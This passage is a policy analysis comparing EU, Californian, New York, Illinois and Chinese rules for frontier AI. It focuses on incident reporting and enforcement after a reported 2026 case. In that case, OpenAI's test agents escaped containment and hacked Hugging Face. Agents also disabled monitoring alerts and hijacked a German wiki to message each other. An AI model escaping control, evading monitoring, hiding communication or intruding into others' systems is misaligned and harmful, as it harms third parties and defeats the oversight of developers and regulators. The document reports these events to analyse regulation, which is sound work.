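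The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. The Commission therefore cannot fine a signatory just for breaking a promise in the Code. But a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to prove that it has complied with Article 55, and the Commission can fine it for breaching that article.

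The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 when the first list came out in August 2025. The number matters little, because most signatories are small companies that are unlikely to have trained a model above the threshold.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, appears on the list.

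A company that doesn't sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also say that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, which hasn't signed, may therefore still have to explain each departure from the Code.

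TC260-003, the Chinese technical document on generative AI, similarly allowed companies to use alternatives, but it had force only through the CAC's practice. In the EU, Article 55 itself requires companies to justify an alternative.

### Powers, fines and dates

The Commission has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
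| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model |
| 93 | Require a provider to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The Commission can evaluate a model when the documents leave doubts about compliance or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can order mitigation under Article 93. Before ordering anything, it may open a dialogue with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

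The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million could face a fine of up to 30% of its turnover. A company with €20 billion could face €600 million. The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law is much lower, at 10 million yuan. Companies can also be fined for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. They can be fined only if they acted intentionally or negligently.

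The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to official answers from the European Commission (2025). Frontier companies replace their models so often that few of these older ones will still matter by then.

### The AI Office's record since August 2026

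The AI Office used its powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

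Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she described some of the questions, which covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. All of these topics correspond to parts of the Code, so companies that had followed it should have had answers ready.

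The office has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations, including the Hugging Face platform, during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies to report all instances in which models breached containment, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions.

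Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question is sensible because most of the regulator's other evidence comes from the companies, which may soon know less about their own models than they report.

The two cases may test where the Act's coverage begins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin reports on lawyers who argue that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. Whatever the status of the escaped model, the Commission can ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they manage the risks of the other models they have on the European market. But a fine for failing to mitigate the risks of an unreleased model would depend on whether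 the Act covers that model.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier also warned that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By the end of November it had not announced a fine or a recall, and the only power it is known to have used was the power to ask questions. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this doesn't show much about its willingness to use the other powers.

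Staffing may limit enforcement. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They can get help from the 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as adviser. The Omnibus legislators evidently saw a staffing problem too, since they wrote in a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force, that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

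### How soft the duty is

Article 55 may be less strict than it looks, because the companies it binds helped to shape the Code that explains it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, but model providers were among the more than 1,000 stakeholders who gave input, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Code's procedure also resembles the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted voluntarily in 2023, which set capability tiers and safeguards for each. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its practices match the Code. OpenAI could match the Code quite easily if the Code was modelled on practices like its own.

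Industry's part in drafting the Code is a weaker objection than it seems. Chinese companies helped draft GB/T 45654, and their chatbots are still kept off the market if they fail it. Regulators need people who know how the technology works, and many of those people work for the companies. The drafters also did not have the final say, since the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge whether the Code was adequate. Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready in time.

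A company also cannot use the Code to negotiate weaker duties than the statute imposes. Following a code carries no presumption of conformity, so if the Code turned out to be too lenient on some risk, the duty to mitigate that risk would remain. The Commission could still evaluate the model and demand stronger safeguards. A signatory would have a decent argument that it had acted in good faith, which might reduce a fine but would not entitle it to keep selling a dangerous model.

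The more serious weakness is that providers set their own acceptance criteria and supply most of the evidence that they have met them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The Code's requirement for outside evaluators helps, but only if they are competent and independent of the company that pays them. The AI Office has been working on requirements for such evaluators, and reported on a workshop about them in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

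How strict the duty is therefore depends largely on how the AI Office responds to the model reports. Suppose a company sets its cyber risk tier so high that a model able to break into a hospital's computer network still counts as acceptable. If the office files the report without comment, the company has in effect written its own rule. But if the office evaluates the model and orders safeguards that the company's criteria did not require, other providers will have good reason to tighten their own criteria.

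## California's SB 53

California's SB 53 relies even more heavily than the EU Code on rules that companies write for themselves. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, but the state does not decide how safe a model has to be. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the statute, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A Carnegie Endowment commentary called it the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

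A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the group's report, according to the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Lobbying by the technology industry then weakened the bill before it passed (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

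### Which developers it covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results. If a company trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the company has a frontier model even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

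A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so an independent laboratory with revenue of $300 million could train one of the world's most capable models without taking them on. A small subsidiary of a big company would count as large because its affiliates' revenue is included.

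Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the compute set as California's threshold. The European Commission could designate a model like that individually, but California has no such power. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can change them. A Michigan bill would cover companies based on how much they spend instead of compute, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

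### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 is concerned with foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
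2. carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
3. evading the control of its developer or user

A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident is large enough. So would a crash in share prices, since the statute excludes losses of equity value. The second item also leaves a gap for misuse. If a criminal gang directed a model throughout an attack on several hospitals, both the gang and the developer could argue that the item doesn't apply because people were overseeing the model. The EU Code requires companies to assess the risk of cyber offence whether or not a person is in charge.

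A "critical safety incident", which a developer has to report, is one of four events:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft or alteration of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

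Only the last of these can happen without harm to anyone. If a spy steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also fell outside the law, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

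### The duties one by one

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
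| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also about their compliance with their framework | Always |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Always |

The company's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The statute does not set capability thresholds or specify which mitigations are sufficient.

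Much of the transparency report is ordinary product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but where it can, it must explain the kind of redaction and the reason. It must also keep the full version for five years.

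Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, so the state's main source of information about such models is the **summaries of risks from internal use**. Developers send these to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, and they are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 addresses in-house models more clearly than China's filing requirement, which does not cover them, or the EU AI Act, whose application to them is disputed. But developers summarise only the assessments they have made, and their own frameworks largely determine how thorough those are.

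Developers must also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will produce an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict.

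The ban on false statements exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable safety forecast would therefore not violate the ban if it turned out to be wrong.

The whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of SB 53 violations but is less specific about dangers that involve no violation. Employees covered by SB 53's own rules have fairly strong protection. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. If a dismissed employee shows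 that reporting a danger contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

### Penalties

A large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

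For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue. The EU maximum for a company of that size is 3%. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so releasing one model without a promised safeguard might count as a single violation or as a new one every day.

SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no penalty for neglecting them. Officials might try to enforce those duties through the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices. SB 53 also gives the state no power to delay or withdraw a model. In November 2026 Newsom proposed adding emergency shutdown authority, baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026).

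### Making companies keep their promises

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to make years of voluntary corporate commitments enforceable by the state. The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The company chooses what to promise, and the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, requires a company to reduce risk regardless of what it has promised.

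This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and neither arranges an outside test before release.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What its framework contains | A promise that outside experts will test every model for cyber risks before release | A promise to consider outside testing where appropriate |
| What it does | Releases a model without outside tests | Releases a model without outside tests |
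| Result under SB 53 | Breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million | Probably no breach |

The public faces the same risk in both cases, but only the company with the better policy has broken the law. A lawyer advising Company A might well suggest replacing "will" with "may" in the next version. The company can make this change at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

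OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised in April 2025, was drafted flexibly before SB 53 became law. It describes its more detailed safeguards as illustrative, not a definitive checklist. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. SB 53 would not stop a company from using such a clause properly, because the company would still be following its framework.

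SB 53 requires a company's framework to address all ten subjects, so the company can't leave it empty. Anyone can read the framework, and a company that deletes a promise has to explain why. This publicity probably works well against an obvious retreat, such as dropping all tests for biological weapons, because journalists and rival companies would notice. It is less useful against a long series of small changes in wording.

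Other laws also limit how far companies can weaken their frameworks. A developer that sells in Europe has to reduce systemic risks there anyway, so a weak Californian framework would save it less work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, combines the EU's vocabulary of systemic risk with a definition of loss of control that closely follows SB 53. But if a company publishes one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a more demanding policy in another document, a court might have to decide which is enforceable.

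Some defenders of the law accept that it sets no safety level and think this is sensible for now. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that early rules may entrench ineffective policies while late ones leave the public exposed. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state makes them disclose what they do and uses the evidence to write better rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation would judge SB 53 mainly by the value of the information it produces.

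This defence depends on companies writing specific frameworks, because legislators would learn little from frameworks that promised only "appropriate" measures. Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat the level of detail as something California still has to settle as it implements the law.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to start with a news report, a whistleblower or the attorney general's own suspicions. The first public accusation of noncompliance came from a watchdog group that had read OpenAI's documents closely.

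### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI could not be certain that the model met its framework's definition of "High" cybersecurity capability, but treated it as High as a precaution.

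Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The accusation concerned safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that acts contrary to its developer's wishes, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

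The disputed wording is in one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Column | What it contains for High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations |
| Associated risk | More cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass technical safeguards could undermine OpenAI's control of other risks |
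| Safeguards | Among others, High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The Midas Project interprets the table as requiring the safeguards in the third column for any model that reaches the threshold in the first. OpenAI interprets the misalignment safeguards as addressing the second risk in the middle column, which arises only if the model is also highly autonomous. OpenAI told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

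In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that it did not look ambiguous. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written by someone with no stake in the later dispute, had interpreted the passage much as the Midas Project did. It concluded that High capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

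The Midas Project's reading is more natural, although OpenAI's is possible because the framework describes its safeguards as specific to each risk. The safeguards column contains a condition about large-scale internal use and could easily have included another about autonomy. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments a company can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that a less autonomous model still needs an assessment, which it may pass easily.

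The evidence about autonomy was also weak. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks for coding agents. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but checked the models' actions only afterwards. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI had nearly admitted that the required safeguards were missing.

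A court would probably have to consider two possible violations: making a false statement about compliance and failing to follow the framework. OpenAI could defend itself against the first by showing that it had interpreted its framework reasonably and in good faith. The statute has no such exception for the second, although an honest mistake might lead to a smaller penalty. In contract law, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no comparable rule for frameworks, so a company could benefit from its own poor drafting.

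No court has decided the question. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. The attorney general's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 concerns the break-in at Hugging Face.

The February dispute resurfaced after that break-in. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its earlier explanation. In a July 2026 article on whether the model had reached the highest danger level in OpenAI's policies, Nolan still described the *Preparedness Framework* as a voluntary commitment, which overlooks SB 53. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). If the new version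 makes misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy, as OpenAI said it intended, it will have narrowed the promise that the Midas Project tried to enforce.

Johnston called the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The case shows one benefit of the law's approach, since outsiders could use OpenAI's own published documents to compare its promise with its conduct. OpenAI was already publishing both kinds of document before SB 53, so the law's contribution was to make a breach punishable. The state has not yet used that power in public.

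### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the three laws a "de facto national framework". Another law firm, Akerman, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose the facts and leaves investors to judge whether the shares are worth buying. The comparison also fits SB 53, except that people who might be harmed by a dangerous model, unlike investors, did not choose to invest in it.

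New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's first version required independent audits, but negotiators removed the requirement after heavy involvement from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept an audit requirement in the law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

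In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have helped by checking which safeguards were in place and whether the company had interpreted its framework the same way before anyone complained. The public would have learned the answer without waiting for a lawsuit. But the Illinois auditors will examine whether companies meet their own standards, so a developer that promises very little should pass easily.

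## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in under three sets of rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Lawmakers and officials in California, Brussels and Beijing had all worried about models escaping in this way. No injuries were reported and the known damage was modest, so the case mainly tests how the rules deal with a serious event that falls well short of a catastrophe.

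About 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found that they had accessed five customer datasets but that its other customer-facing models and data were unaffected. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The company said it had not known the agents were out of control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

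### Why SB 53 did not require a report

According to Pho, California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Each of the statute's four kinds of "critical safety incident" has a condition.

| Kind of incident | Condition | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below both figures |
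| Loss of control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them | Death or bodily injury as a result | No known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test of such behaviour | Open to argument |

SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state about a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury." OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but if nobody is hurt, a developer doesn't have to report a loss of control, even one that lasts for days.

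The state could have invoked the clause on deception. The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because the company was testing the agents' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive it. But breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deception, and the state would also have had to show that a break-in to get test answers revealed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Its conclusion that the event did not meet the requirements is reasonable, though a bolder regulator might have disagreed.

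A later discovery fits the clause better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

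### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the opening allegations cite SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a practice that violates another statute is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges, for example, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If one of those policies was in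 the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow, the same conduct could violate both laws.

Bonta can still use the older Unfair Competition Law against any misleading business statement, including one in a blog post. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower and might not cover a general assurance that test environments are secure.

In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises of robust monitoring and secure test environments misled the public, because OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it knew of the danger, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

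A cautious lawyer might conclude from this that a company should warn less and promise less, and SB 53 has the same weakness. The nuisance claim reduces the incentive to stay quiet because it concerns the danger itself and does not depend on what the company said. Bonta argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments.

The nuisance claim has to involve the wider public, and Hugging Face is one company, so Bonta alleges a pattern that includes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with health records. According to Xinhua, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

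Bonta also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. This is less damning than it sounds, because evaluators measuring how well a model can hack need a version that will not refuse. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI tested such models in an environment that could not contain them and did not watch closely enough.

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading message to a customer. For a company of OpenAI's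 size, the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more than the penalties.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July and to stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. In the complaint, Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling and says it answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, which supports Pusateri's point about the industry, but that point would be a weak defence if OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

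Bonta may have another source of leverage. When he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Other developers have signed no such agreement, so it could not serve as a general rule.

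California's frontier AI statute was therefore not named on the front of the state's complaint. Much older general law filled the gap, but slowly and only in part. The state sued four months after the attack and had to investigate before it learned how many incidents there had been. A reporting duty covering these incidents would have given the state much of that information without a subpoena.

### Calls to amend SB 53

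According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, although the company had opposed the bill before it passed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

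SB 53 already covers models in training, and its definition of a critical safety incident is not limited to released models. Dropping the requirement of injury would be the more important change. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an attack on the developer's own systems, although Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

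Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Under that bill, a model's autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested could have counted as a safety incident even if no one was injured, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

There is no sign that the legislature has amended SB 53 since the break-in. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to ensure.

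### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made the break-in reportable but may not cover future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, argues that the break-in did not have to be reported, because Article 2(8) exempts tests before a model reaches the market and Article 55's duty to report incidents concerns models with market access.

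Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as something a company does deliberately to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. The escape does not fit this definition well, because OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside such an environment. One could still argue that the test became real-world testing when the agents reached Hugging Face.

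The exemption may also depend on which models took part. Küsters refers to an unreleased model, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of several. If any of them was on the European market at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for that model.

Even if Article 55 applies, the event has to be a "serious incident". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such. The break-in might qualify as a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights if the five datasets contained Europeans' personal data. It might also qualify as serious harm to property if the damage was large enough, but neither classification is obvious. The EU rules are still broader than SB 53 here, because an incident can be serious under EU law without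 injuring anyone.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a five-day deadline specifically for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. OpenAI said afterwards that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, but The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the company had signed one.

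OpenAI's reporting to Brussels has been uneven. It filed an incident report about the hijacked wiki, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about a separate event, the RubyGems incident, but had received no formal report. Euractiv added that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

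OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because it affected another company, but thought the wiki takeover looked like a research finding. A developer's first classification of an event can therefore decide whether a regulator learns of it promptly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

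Once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, it responded to the break-in by sending formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, civil society groups want it to follow these with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### A Chinese laboratory in the same position

TC260 closely describes this kind of event in version 3.0 of the Framework. An agent with a legitimate task may overstep the rules, form its own intention to attack and break into other systems. TC260 warns that this can happen when limits on the model's behaviour, isolation of the test environment and real-time monitoring are inadequate. Bonta blames much the same failures in the complaint, but a Chinese laboratory could lawfully ignore TC260's warning.

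*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. A Chinese developer would still not necessarily have had to report this event, because the Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, and these agents were in an internal test.

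The Cybersecurity Law's duty to report incidents is more likely to apply, since it also covers laboratories. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, an ordinary operator must report within four hours any incident graded "relatively large" or higher. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than one million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan. The known facts about the Hugging Face break-in do not show harm on that scale.

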